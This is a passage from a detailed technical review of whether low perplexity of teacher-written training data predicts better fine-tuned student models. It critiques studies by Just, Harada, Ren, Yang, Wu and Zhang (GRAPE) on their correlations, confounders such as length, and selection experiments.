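A final answer can become more probable even without a valid calculation and check before it, as another of Just and colleagues' examples shows. They scored the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3". The model gave the first "3" a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. Since the answer is wrong, the second figure must come from consistency with the earlier text. The prediction is reasonable, because someone who has just written that 1+1 is 3 will probably give 3 as the answer, but the high probability is a poor sign that the reasoning suits the student.

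Just and colleagues add that their score, LALP, can detect the unjustified second "3" because it cuts off earlier context. That seems wrong for this example, because LALP keeps the earlier tokens of the same step and a few preceding steps, and both 3s are in one short sentence.

Two further examples suggest that the effect is stronger for numbers than for phrasing. In a trace that computes (2457 − 1)/2 = 1228, the probability of the result's first digit rose from 71% to 99.99% at the next mention, and was still 99.4% when the number appeared in a later subtraction. In the phrase "divisors come in pairs", the probability of "come" rose only from 27% to 51% on its second use. Once the trace has fixed a number, later mentions have to repeat it, but a phrase can always be reworded. Just and colleagues picked these four examples by hand and don't name the model that scored them. The examples illustrate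 the effect, but measuring its size across ordinary traces would take a broader sample.

### Full context against local context

For that, Just and colleagues took about 800 traces from each of three teachers, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and scored every token twice. One score used the question and the whole trace up to that point, and the other used the question and only the most recent text. The gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

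$$\text{Gap}(t) = \ln p(y_t \mid x, \text{all earlier tokens}) - \ln p(y_t \mid x, \text{recent tokens})$$

A gap of 0.7 nats means the full context doubled the token's probability. In the first tenth of a trace, the average gap was between 0.7 and 0.85 nats. It grew steadily with position for all three teachers, rising by between 0.1 and almost 0.3 nats by the last tenth. Qwen3-32B, which Just and colleagues describe as verbose and repetitive, had the largest gap throughout.

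They interpret the gap as a sign of self-conditioning. Its growth with position fits that interpretation, since later tokens have more text to echo. But most of the gap is there from the start, and the growth adds at most about 0.3 nats. Self-conditioning may also explain some of the early gap, because these traces often exceed 12,000 tokens, so even the first tenth of one is a long text.

The larger problem is that earlier context helps a model predict later text both when that text builds on the context and when it needlessly repeats it. If a solution defines *n* as the number of divisors on its first page and uses *n* on its fifth, a model that can't see the definition will predict the fifth page less well. The gap includes this loss as well as the effect of needless repetition. To separate the two, one could delete only the restatements from a trace and score the rest with its full context.

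The paper's average scores are also hard to reconcile with a positive gap. For the three teachers' traces and a 7-billion-parameter student, the average log-probability with full context is between −0.70 and −0.80, while LALP is between −0.24 and −0.28, so the text looks more predictable with less context. LALP gives every step equal weight, which might explain part of the difference, but it would have to account for a gap of 0.7 nats or more in the other direction. The size of the gap is therefore less reliable than its growth along the trace.

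### How much of the score comes from filler

Just and colleagues also tried to measure which kinds of token a score depends on. They sorted the tokens of 500 long responses into categories and calculated each category's share of the "probability mass", which is the sum of its tokens' probabilities divided by the sum over all tokens:

| Kind of token | Full context | Local context |
|---|---|---|
| Filler, such as "Okay" and "So" | 42.3% | 18.7% |
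| Mathematics and symbols | 31.2% | 48.6% |
| Reasoning transitions, such as "therefore" | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Other | 13.7% | 10.3% |

Just and colleagues conclude that predictable filler dominates the full-context score and that local scoring shifts the emphasis to the reasoning. The measure can't support the first conclusion because it favours predictable tokens by construction. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 99 times as much mass as one with a probability of 0.01, regardless of how much either contributes to the reasoning.

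Perplexity depends on surprisal, which is lower for more probable tokens. If a response has ten filler tokens at a probability of 0.95 and ten mathematical tokens at 0.30, filler makes up half of the tokens and 76% of the probability mass, but only 4% of the total surprisal. The relevant figure for dilution is filler's share of the tokens. If filler is more predictable than the average token, as Just and colleagues say, that share must be below its 42.3% share of the probability mass. For example, it would be 33% if the average probability were 0.9 for filler and 0.7 for all tokens. That would still be plenty to distort a ranking if another teacher's traces contained half as much filler.

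The change between the two columns is also puzzling. Both describe the same responses, so only the token probabilities should change, not the number of tokens in each category. Relative to a mathematical token, the average filler token would have to become about 3.5 times less probable once the model loses the earlier context. One would expect the reverse, since "Okay" is easy to predict with little context, while the last digit of 177 is easy to predict only if the number has already appeared.

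A separate count over 440 responses fits the example of 177 better. Just and colleagues looked only at low-probability tokens and found that mathematics and symbols made up a larger share of them under local scoring than under full context. This is the more useful of the two measurements because low-probability tokens contribute most of the surprisal, and so account for most of the difference in perplexity between responses.

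## Whether lower perplexity goes with better fine-tuned models

Three large studies have fine-tuned many models to check how often perplexity ranks training sets wrongly. They ranked the training sets by perplexity and by the accuracy of the resulting models, then compared the two rankings. In all three, lower perplexity tends to go with better students, but the tendency is much weaker in some settings than in others, and in one study it disappears when three of the eleven teachers are left out.

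The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation. If *d* is the difference between a training set's two ranks, and *n* training sets have no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Its sign also depends on how a paper reports it. If training sets with low surprisal produce accurate students, the correlation between surprisal and accuracy is negative. Some papers instead rank both measures from best to worst, which makes the correlation positive, and others print only the absolute value.

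### A thousand models, ten datasets

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three studies and supports perplexity most strongly. It used 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten English datasets. Three datasets contain general instructions, two contain code, two contain maths, and three come from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks. The researchers trained every model on 1,000 examples from each dataset, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which made 240 runs. Mixed datasets, larger samples and other variations brought the total to 1,070, of which 1,059 finished.

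They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge, exams and instruction-following, and report results mainly for ten of the base models. When they broke the results down by benchmark and model, lower perplexity went with larger gains "in many tasks and models". Their abstract makes the stronger claim that perplexity "consistently predicts" the benefit of fine-tuning.

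Two rival predictors did worse. The average length of a dataset's examples had only a modest correlation with the gains. For topical similarity, Harada and colleagues compared each dataset with each benchmark using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Its correlation with the gains was 0.112, too small to distinguish from chance. (This is a Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks.)

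Broad topic did matter, since the maths datasets brought the largest gains on the maths benchmarks and code data helped with coding. BERTScore may therefore be a poor measure of whether a dataset teaches the skill that a benchmark tests. The length measure also seems to count the passage that a question is about, which would make it a poor measure of response length. FLAN's reading-comprehension set averages 262 words per example, although the answers in its source datasets are mostly short phrases.

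The evidence is also narrower than the number of models makes it look. For any one student and benchmark, the comparison covers only ten datasets, and three of them are FLAN sets, which made most benchmark results worse. FLAN answers tend to be very short, with no reasoning, and they are probably hard for a base model to predict because they have no easy tokens to bring down the average. But bare answers can also harm results by teaching a model to stop showing its working, as they probably did with Mistral in Ren and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment. High perplexity and poor results would then go together without the first causing the second. Harada and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers could test whether the relation holds without the FLAN sets.

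### Several strategies for the same questions

A developer choosing among responses to fixed questions needs a different comparison, which Ren and colleagues made in their 2025 paper on generation strategies. They paired three student models with 17 tasks, for 51 combinations. For each combination, they trained the student on the output of every available strategy, usually six, and compared the strategies' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by perplexity. They computed perplexity on three samples of 50 questions and averaged the results.

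They summarise the agreement with a weighted Spearman correlation. Each rank gets a weight *w*, and the correlation is

$$\rho_w = \frac{\sum w_i (R_{1,i}-\bar R_1)(R_{2,i}-\bar R_2)}{\sqrt{\sum w_i (R_{1,i}-\bar R_1)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum w_i (R_{2,i}-\bar R_2)^2}}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two ranks and the bars mark weighted averages. The weight is the standard deviation of the accuracies that the strategies reached on that task with that student. A task on which the strategies differ by 6 points therefore counts about ten times as much as one on which they differ by 0.6. This suits the purpose. On PIQA, where every strategy with written reasoning did about equally well, a wrong ranking costs nearly nothing, while on API-Bank it can cost more than 20 points.

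The weighted correlation for plain perplexity was 0.301, which is positive because lower perplexity counts as the better rank. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, perplexity puts about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. A reward model, which is trained to judge the quality of answers, did slightly worse at 0.271. On six planning tasks that Ren and colleagues tested separately, the correlation for perplexity was only 0.198, even though the choice of strategy mattered more there.

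The weighting gives noisy tasks extra weight, because the spread of accuracies includes random variation between training runs. API-Bank is probably an example, given its small test set and the wide spread between Mistral's repeated runs. Such noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.301.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang and colleagues studied long reasoning traces. They took 5,000 problems from a large maths collection, a third each from the harder part of MATH, olympiads, and the American competitions AIME and AMC. Eleven teacher models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, each solved the whole set three times, producing 33 datasets. They fine-tuned five base models on each dataset, for a total of 165 training runs across 55 teacher-student pairs. They scored each student on four maths benchmarks, with four attempts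 per problem, and averaged the scores over each pair's three runs.

For each student, they correlated the accuracies with several measures of the teachers' traces. These are the averages over the five students, as absolute values:

| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters in the teacher | 0.01 |
| Teacher's own accuracy on the benchmarks | 0.23 |
| Share of traces with a correct final answer | 0.33 |
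| Average surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) | 0.49 |
| Quality as judged by a language model | 0.52 |
| Average length in tokens | 0.53 |
| Rule-based quality score | 0.65 |

Surprisal predicted the students' accuracy better than the teacher's size or skill did, but no better than the number of tokens did. Yang and colleagues' own measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, reached 0.86. The rule-based score gives 30% of its weight to length and the rest to how often the words "check", "verify", "perhaps", "might", "therefore" and "since" appear. It uses no information about the student, yet it predicted accuracy better than the students' own probabilities did.

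Absolute values don't show whether lower or higher perplexity was better, but the raw scores in the appendix give the signs. For Qwen-3-14B, the squared rank differences sum to 272, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 272/1,320 = −0.24. The other students have correlations of −0.42 (LLaMA-3.1-8B), −0.55 (Qwen-2.5-7B), −0.55 (Qwen-3-4B) and −0.70 (Qwen-2.5-3B). All five are negative, so lower perplexity went with better students. The correlations for length and the rule-based score are positive in all five cases, so longer traces and more checking words also went with better students.

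With only eleven teachers, a correlation must reach about 0.62 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. The correlation for surprisal reaches that level for one student, Qwen-2.5-3B, and the correlation for length does for one other, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The difference between averages of 0.49 and 0.53 therefore means very little.

### A peak in the middle

A correlation also assumes that the relation runs in one direction. The full results for Qwen-2.5-7B suggest that it doesn't:

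| Teacher | Average surprisal (nats) | Average length (tokens) | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 10,993 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 8,798 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 10,474 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 13,146 | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 10,887 | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 0.80 | 12,571 | 45.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 9,070 | 52.0% |
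| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 12,078 | 47.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3,643 | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.24 | 2,552 | 40.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3,823 | 42.7% |

(For DeepSeek-R1, Yang and colleagues print 47.3% in some places and 47.8% in others. Only the second figure reproduces their correlation of 0.55.)

Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest perplexity, 1.74 (a surprisal of 0.55 nats), and the student trained on them reached 47.6% accuracy. Qwen-3-8B's traces had a higher perplexity, 1.91 (0.65 nats), but the student trained on them reached 52.0%. With GPT-OSS-20B's traces, at 3.88 (1.36 nats), the student reached only 42.7%. This pattern is part of the evidence for Yang and colleagues' view that a good trace must be both familiar and informative.

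The points fit the curve only loosely, though. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 lie within 0.03 nats of one another, but their students' accuracies differ by up to 7 points. Among the three teachers with the highest surprisal, student accuracy rises with surprisal. The fall on the left side depends on just two teachers, Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super. Magistral-Small had the lowest benchmark score of all eleven teachers, 71.0%, so students may learn less from its traces for reasons unrelated to familiarity. That explanation works less well for Nemotron-Super, which scored 82.3%, almost the same as Qwen-3-8B.

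### What happens without the three brief teachers

The last three rows of the table differ from the others in length as well as surprisal. Their traces average between 2,500 and 3,900 tokens, while those in each of the other eight rows average at least 8,700. Students trained on these shorter traces also did worse than those trained on any of the other eight sets. Any measure that separates these three sets from the rest will therefore correlate fairly well with student performance, even if it can't rank the other eight.

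The eleven teachers form 55 pairs. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the teacher with lower surprisal is the better one in 37 of them, but 24 of those 37 pairs consist of one of the three brief teachers and one of the other eight. Among pairs of those eight, the teacher with lower surprisal is better in 13 and worse in 14, with one tie.

Recalculating the correlations without the three brief teachers gives the same picture for the other students:

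| Student | Surprisal, all 11 | Surprisal, 8 long-writing | Length, all 11 | Length, 8 long-writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | −0.24 | +0.67 | +0.49 | −0.19 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.42 | +0.43 | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.55 | +0.10 | +0.45 | −0.43 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.55 | +0.07 | +0.57 | −0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.70 | −0.31 | +0.47 | −0.36 |
| Average | −0.49 | +0.19 | +0.53 | −0.18 |

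Both averages change sign, while the rule-based score stays positive but drops from 0.65 to 0.18. None of the correlations over eight teachers is statistically significant, and choosing which teachers to drop after seeing the results can be misleading, so the table is not evidence that high perplexity is better. It does show that the original −0.49 came almost entirely from the contrast between teachers that write short responses and those that write long ones. Perplexity would not have reliably helped a developer who had already decided to use a teacher that writes long responses.

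One pattern in the second column may be more than noise. Higher surprisal went with better results for the largest student and worse results for the smallest, with the others in between. Dang and colleagues also found that student size affects whether low or high perplexity is better. Perhaps a larger student can make use of less familiar reasoning. But all five students learned from the same teachers, so their results are not independent.

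### Why the studies give different answers

Harada and colleagues compared datasets from different domains, while the other two groups compared responses to the same questions. When the domain varies, perplexity can reflect large differences, such as those between ordinary explanations and one-word quiz answers, or between subjects that were common in the student's training data and subjects that were rare. Those differences disappear when every response answers the same question. The responses then differ in the teacher's wording, its route to the answer and the amount of filler, which are the features that most easily distort perplexity. The strong result for choosing a dataset is therefore compatible with the weak one for choosing a response.

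The experiments also differ in response length. Ren and colleagues' responses are often a few hundred tokens long, while most of Yang and colleagues' traces run to around 10,000. Long traces leave far more room for restatements and repeated numbers. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it may then depend more on how often the teacher repeats itself than on how well its reasoning suits the student. This should make perplexity a weaker predictor for long traces, though none of the three studies varied only length.

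The third reason is that Spearman correlation can't represent a peak. It can handle a curved relation only if the relation keeps going in the same direction. Suppose that five teachers, in order of increasing surprisal, produce accuracies of 40%, 51%, 60%, 50% and 41%. Surprisal clearly matters here, but the correlation is only 0.1. The correlation also depends on where the candidates lie relative to the peak, since it would be +1 for the first three teachers alone and −1 for the last three.

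A peak in usefulness at an intermediate perplexity could reconcile much of the evidence. If most of the datasets in Harada and colleagues' study were above that peak for the base models, lower perplexity would look reliably better. Yang and colleagues' teachers lie on both sides of the peak for at least some students, so preferring lower perplexity would only help rule out the most unfamiliar teachers. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has located the peak for both kinds of data, and the best level in nats may not carry over from short answers to long traces.

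### What a correlation cannot separate

The researchers controlled for correctness better than for any other confounder. Ren and colleagues gave the teachers the right answer for nearly all tasks outside maths, checked the output, and allowed up to three attempts. In a separate test, they removed wrong solutions or replaced them with rewritten correct ones, and the students' overall accuracy changed by less than 2%. Yang and colleagues kept wrong traces, but between 78% and 86% of each teacher's traces were correct, so correctness is unlikely to explain large differences. These checks cover only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

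The effect of length is harder to remove because length affects both perplexity and student accuracy. A brief teacher leaves out predictable filler, which raises the perplexity of its responses. It may also leave out checks and intermediate steps that a student needs, which lowers the student's accuracy. The results for the three brief teachers fit this explanation just as well as the idea that their style was too foreign to the students. Long traces can also hurt a teacher's results. Yang and colleagues cut off the students' answers at 32,768 tokens and suggest that this limit may have affected the results for Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, whose traces are among the longest.

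Teachers also differ in their methods, habits of checking and typical mistakes, which all change along with perplexity. Surprisal seems to have measured the teacher more than the match between teacher and student. The order of the eleven teachers by surprisal was identical for four of the five students, and for the fifth only two neighbours, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, swapped places. But the best teacher was QwQ-32B for Qwen-3-14B, Qwen-3-8B for Qwen-2.5-3B, and Qwen-3-4B-Thinking for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The surprisal ranking can't predict these differences because it hardly changes from one student to the next.

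Comparing several datasets from the same teacher would remove this confounder. Yang and colleagues had three datasets from each teacher, but found that their dataset-level scores barely differed among the three, and they averaged these scores before calculating the correlations.

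## Experiments in which perplexity chose among answers to the same question

To test whether choosing answers by perplexity improves training, which a correlation across teachers can't show, researchers used a student model to score several answers to each question. They trained the student on the answers with the lowest perplexity and compared the result with training on answers drawn at random from the same pool. The random draw matters because almost any selection looks good next to a poor dataset. Choosing by perplexity usually beats a random draw when the candidates are short or come from a single teacher. It gains much less, and sometimes does worse than a random draw, when the candidates are long traces from several teachers.

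### Familiarity or detail

When Ren and colleagues proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2024, the usual explanation for the success of model-written answers was that they contained more detail. They concluded from their experiments that familiarity also had a significant effect on learning. Sets of answers with similar amounts of detail could still train student models differently.

Ren and colleagues' 2025 experiments also suggest that detail is not the main cause. They reused their 2024 prompts for direct and step-by-step answers. In the 2024 algebra data, the step-by-step answers were over a third longer than the direct ones. But across the 51 combinations of student and task in the 2025 experiments, students averaged 62.35% after training on GPT-4o's step-by-step answers and 63.21% after training on its direct ones. These results don't prove that familiarity is the main cause, because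 on the two commonsense tasks the step-by-step answers also had the lower perplexity.

A cleaner experiment keeps the text fixed and changes only which tokens the student learns from. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, did this with reference solutions from MATH and from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They left every token in the text but excluded from the loss those with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning that the student gave them a probability below 40%. For comparison, they trained the same students on every token of the reference solutions, and on the students' own answers, sampled up to 32 times per question and kept only if correct. The table gives changes relative to the student's score before training, so a fall from 50% to 40% appears as −20%.

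| Student and training task | Training text | Trained task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Full solutions | −21.8% | −38.2% |
| | Own answers | +5.7% | −8.1% |
| | Masked solutions | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Full solutions | −22.8% | −36.7% |
| | Own answers | +9.1% | −1.7% |
| | Masked solutions | +7.8% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Full solutions | −2.2% | −34.7% |
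| | Own answers | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| | Masked solutions | +3.2% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | Full solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| | Own answers | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| | Masked solutions | +6.4% | −0.3% |

Masking prevented nearly all the forgetting and improved results on the trained task more than training on the full solutions did. This counts against the view that a student learns most from surprising tokens, since masking removes the tokens with the largest gradients. However, the full solutions were a weak baseline. Both students had already been instruction-tuned, and training on the full solutions made them worse even at the trained task.

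Some of the protection may also come from the students learning very little. Gemma's results after masked training on MBPP, 0.0% and +0.4%, are about what no training would give. Wu and colleagues attribute the preserved abilities to smaller changes in the model's weights. Both students improved on MATH, however, so masking doesn't always stop learning.

A fourth kind of training text shows that low perplexity can protect old abilities without teaching the new one. When Llama 3 8B rephrased the MBPP solutions in its own style, their average perplexity fell from 4.83 to 1.69. Training on the rephrased solutions instead of the originals cut the model's losses on other tasks from 34.7% to 5.3%, but its MBPP score fell by 9.6%, compared with 2.2% after training on the originals. Wu and colleagues note that rephrasing can introduce errors. Such errors may explain the larger drop, and a low average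 perplexity doesn't reveal them.

### GRAPE's gains and their controls

GRAPE, the method that keeps the responses the student finds most probable, has the strongest results in favour of perplexity. Zhang and colleagues first tested it on UltraInteract, a dataset of about 80,800 coding, maths and logic questions with more than 280,000 answers laid out in steps. They had six other models write many more answers, discarded those with wrong results, and let GRAPE choose as many answers per question as the original dataset had. These are the students' averages over nine scores from six benchmarks:

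| Student | Original answers | Llama-3.1-405B only | Three times as many, at random | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1% | 42.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% |

GRAPE won every comparison, including those with the strongest teacher's answers, but its largest gains may be overstated. After training on the original answers, Qwen2.5-7B has the same two scores on the TheoremQA benchmark (14.6% and 10.5%) as Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model, which looks like a copying error. Without that benchmark, GRAPE's lead over the original answers shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.4. Some of the losses with random answers also look like formatting problems. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.0% to 11.2% on MATH problems that it had to solve by writing a program, but only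 from 29.7% to 25.5% when it reasoned in words.

None of these comparisons includes a random draw of the same size from the same pool. A smaller test with Mistral-7B comes closer. With one answer per question, the student averaged 29.8% when trained on the most probable answers and 27.1% when trained on random ones. However, the random answers came from the enlarged pool, while the most probable ones apparently came from the original dataset.

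The experiment on the Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 data has a proper control. Every column below uses the same 350,000 questions with one answer each. (The published table labels the least probable answers "Highest", evidently by mistake.)

| Student | Least probable | Random | Original fine-tuning answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 30.5% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 31.9% |
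| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.1% | 43.4% | 48.6% |

For all three students, the order is what the familiarity hypothesis predicts. GRAPE beats a random draw by 2.4 to 3.9 points, and training on all 1.03 million answers by 1.7 to 3.8 points. This is the best evidence that choosing low-perplexity answers can work on ordinary training data.

Part of GRAPE's gain may come from the answers' sources. The pool combines the original fine-tuning answers with answers that had won a comparison in a separate preference dataset. The original answers alone did worse than a random mixture of the two, so the preference winners were probably better training data. About two thirds of a random draw would be preference winners. If accuracy rises in proportion to their share, a set of only winners would close between a third and a little over half of the gap between random choice and GRAPE. Zhang and colleagues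 don't list the sources of the answers GRAPE chose, so this is an upper limit on how much of the gap the sources could explain.

Answer length may also have affected the results. AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks, uses a judge model to compare the student's answers with a reference model's, and reports both a raw win rate and one corrected for length. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral-7B on GRAPE's choices. Compared with training on an existing set of answers from the same teacher, this raised the raw win rate from 24.3% to 33.1%, but the corrected rate only from 25.8% to 28.1%. Most of the raw gain therefore probably came from longer answers. This also hints that GRAPE ranks by average probability per token, since ranking by whole-text probability would have favoured short answers.

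The same paper found a limit to the benefit of familiarity. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it write new answers, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. On the UltraInteract questions, these copies scored 4 to 7 points lower on average than copies trained on the original answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of diversity. Wu and colleagues' students did well when trained on their own answers, but those students were instruction-tuned models that got worse when trained on the reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues instead compared self-written answers with good answers from other models.

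GRAPE's explanation also predicts that familiar answers change the model less. The measured difference was tiny, as training moved Mistral-7B's weights a distance of 8.006 with GRAPE's answers and 8.029 with the least probable ones.

### Answers from a single teacher

Just and colleagues also found perplexity useful for choosing among one teacher's answers. They took maths questions of medium to high difficulty from MATH, sampled 16 answers to each, and formed training sets with low, middle and high average log-probability under the student. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 35.3% on seven maths benchmarks before training on these sets.

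| Teacher | Least probable third | Middle third | Most probable third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.2% | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 32.0% | 34.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 31.3% | 31.9% |

The order is the same for every teacher, and it stayed the same when Just and colleagues trained a different student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the answers of Qwen2.5-72B (35.0%, 37.8% and 41.2%) and Gemma (37.7%, 40.6% and 44.8%). Five comparisons in the expected order are hard to attribute to chance, although each accuracy seems to come from one training run.

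Most of these sets, though, made the first student worse. It improved only when trained on the most probable third of answers from Qwen2.5-72B or QwQ-32B, and all three of Gemma's sets harmed it. Perplexity correctly ranked answers from the same teacher but did not show whether the best of them were worth using.

It is unclear whether the responses were divided into thirds within each question or across all questions. The main text mentions thirds, while the appendix describes choosing among the 16 answers to each question. If the thirds were taken across all questions, the least probable third would contain more of the unusual or difficult questions, and the experiment would partly test which questions to train on.

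### Three teachers in one pool

The advantage disappeared when Just and colleagues pooled long traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B for 817 difficult maths questions. All the traces had correct final answers. With one trace per question, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.2% after training on the most probable traces and 40.7% after training on random ones. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 63.2% and 65.1%, respectively.

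These gaps are too small to show that perplexity helps one student and hurts the other. Three of the seven benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, but each benchmark has equal weight in the average. The smaller student's gain depends on two extra correct answers on the 30-question AIME 2025. If each of the 1,746 questions had equal weight, random choice would be slightly ahead for that student too, at 50.0% against 49.5%. For the larger student, about three quarters of the deficit comes from four questions on a 40-question test. The sampling error of each seven-benchmark average is about two points, not counting variation between training runs.

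What the score chose is more revealing. Only 7% to 9% of the selected traces came from QwQ-32B, compared with a third under random choice, and QwQ-32B was the best of the three teachers for both students:

| Teacher | 7B student: perplexity | Accuracy | 32B student: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.01 | 36.5% | 2.23 | 63.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.10 | 41.7% | 2.43 | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.22 | 39.9% | 2.45 | 65.9% |

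Perplexity puts the worst teacher first and the best second, which only partly reverses the teachers' ranking, though Just and colleagues call this an inversion. The rank correlation between low perplexity and accuracy is −0.5 for both students, but with three teachers, half of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that bad. The stronger part of their case is their explanation for Qwen3-32B's position, that its repetitive traces gain most from self-conditioning.

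The mix of teachers can explain the larger student's loss in accuracy. If a mixed training set gave the weighted average of the accuracies its teachers give alone, equal shares would produce 67.2%, and the shares that resulted from selecting by perplexity would produce about 65.3%. The predicted loss of 1.8 points almost exactly matches the measured one, although the student scored about two points lower than predicted with both mixed sets. For the smaller student, the same calculation predicts a loss of 0.9 points instead of the measured gain of 0.5. Selecting by perplexity may therefore still have picked somewhat better traces within each teacher's output, but a difference this small could easily be noise.

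DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average perplexity of the three but supplied nearly half of the selected traces, so average perplexity doesn't fully explain the choices. Perhaps the perplexity of its traces varies more from question to question. A source with widely spread scores can often have the lowest score for a question even when its average is high.

The selected traces also gave the lowest training loss, as GRAPE's did, but the student's accuracy improved only with GRAPE. A low training loss therefore doesn't indicate that the selection worked.

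### One trace out of 33

Yang and colleagues ran the largest selection test on long traces. For each problem, they had 33 traces from their eleven teachers. They built one training set from the traces with the lowest average surprisal and another from randomly chosen traces, then tested the students on the same four benchmarks as before.

| Student | Random | Lowest surprisal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
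| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | +1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | +0.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | +1.0 |

Choosing by perplexity gained an average of 1.1 points over random choice. Cruder rules gained more from the same pool. Choosing traces by their length and their use of words such as "check" and "perhaps" gained an average of 3.8 points, and choosing the traces that a language model judged best gained 4.6.

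Even this small gain varies across the benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 problems and the other three tests have 30 or 40 each, but all four count equally in the average. On MATH500, lowest-surprisal selection beat random choice by 4.2 points for Qwen-3-14B and 6.0 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but did worse by 3.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 6.4 for Qwen-3-4B. The average gain on MATH500 across the five students was 0.2 points.

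Yang and colleagues say they trained each student with three random seeds and averaged the results, which should reduce noise. But the scores in the table may come from single runs. All 70 scores on the two AIME tests are multiples of 1/120, as expected if one trained model attempted 30 problems four times. Averages over three models would usually fall between these values.

Most of the gain over random choice probably comes from avoiding bad teachers. Random choice takes about 27% of its traces from the three brief teachers, whose students all did poorly. In a later test, Yang and colleagues cut the pool to seven teachers, removing two of the three brief ones and two of the best. Random choice from this smaller pool reached 72.8% for Qwen-3-14B and 47.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, about the same as choosing by surprisal from the full pool (73.4% and 46.4%), which required scoring 165,000 traces.

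Choosing a single teacher by surprisal worked no better. With 200 traces from each of six candidates, this method selected Magistral-Small for every student. Its students averaged 44.4%, compared with an expected 45.3% for a teacher picked at random and 49.4% for the best teacher for each student.

### One strategy for the whole training set

Ren and colleagues also used perplexity on each of their 50-question samples to choose a generation strategy, then measured how accurate students became. For a developer who instead ignored the scores and always used one strategy, the best choice was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers.

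| How the strategy was chosen | 17 main tasks | 6 planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six common strategies | 62.99% | 39.69% |
| Lowest perplexity | 63.83% | 42.54% |
| Always Claude | 63.56% | 46.42% |
| Best strategy for each student and task | 65.08% | 49.88% |

On the main tasks, choosing by perplexity achieved about 40% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. It beat always using Claude's answers by an average of 0.27 points, which is about as large a lead as one would expect from sampling error alone. Nearly all of that lead came from one student model, Llama 3, which gained 0.72 points, while Mistral gained 0.03 and Qwen2.5 gained 0.07.

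The comparison on the main tasks is slightly unfair to perplexity, because a developer could not have known in advance that Claude would do best on them. The planning tasks, from the PlanBench benchmark, are a fairer test. On these, a developer who kept using Claude because it had been a good teacher on the main tasks would have done 3.9 points better than one who chose by perplexity. For Mistral, the difference was 9.2 points, with 51.9% for Claude and 42.7% for the strategies with the lowest perplexity.

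Choosing by perplexity still beat the average strategy on the planning tasks by 2.9 points. Perplexity was a useful guide for a developer who knew nothing about the teachers, but a poor reason to drop a teacher that had already done well on similar work.

### Why the pool matters

Measured against random choice, the gains from these experiments are:

| Pool | Gain from low perplexity (points) |
|---|---|
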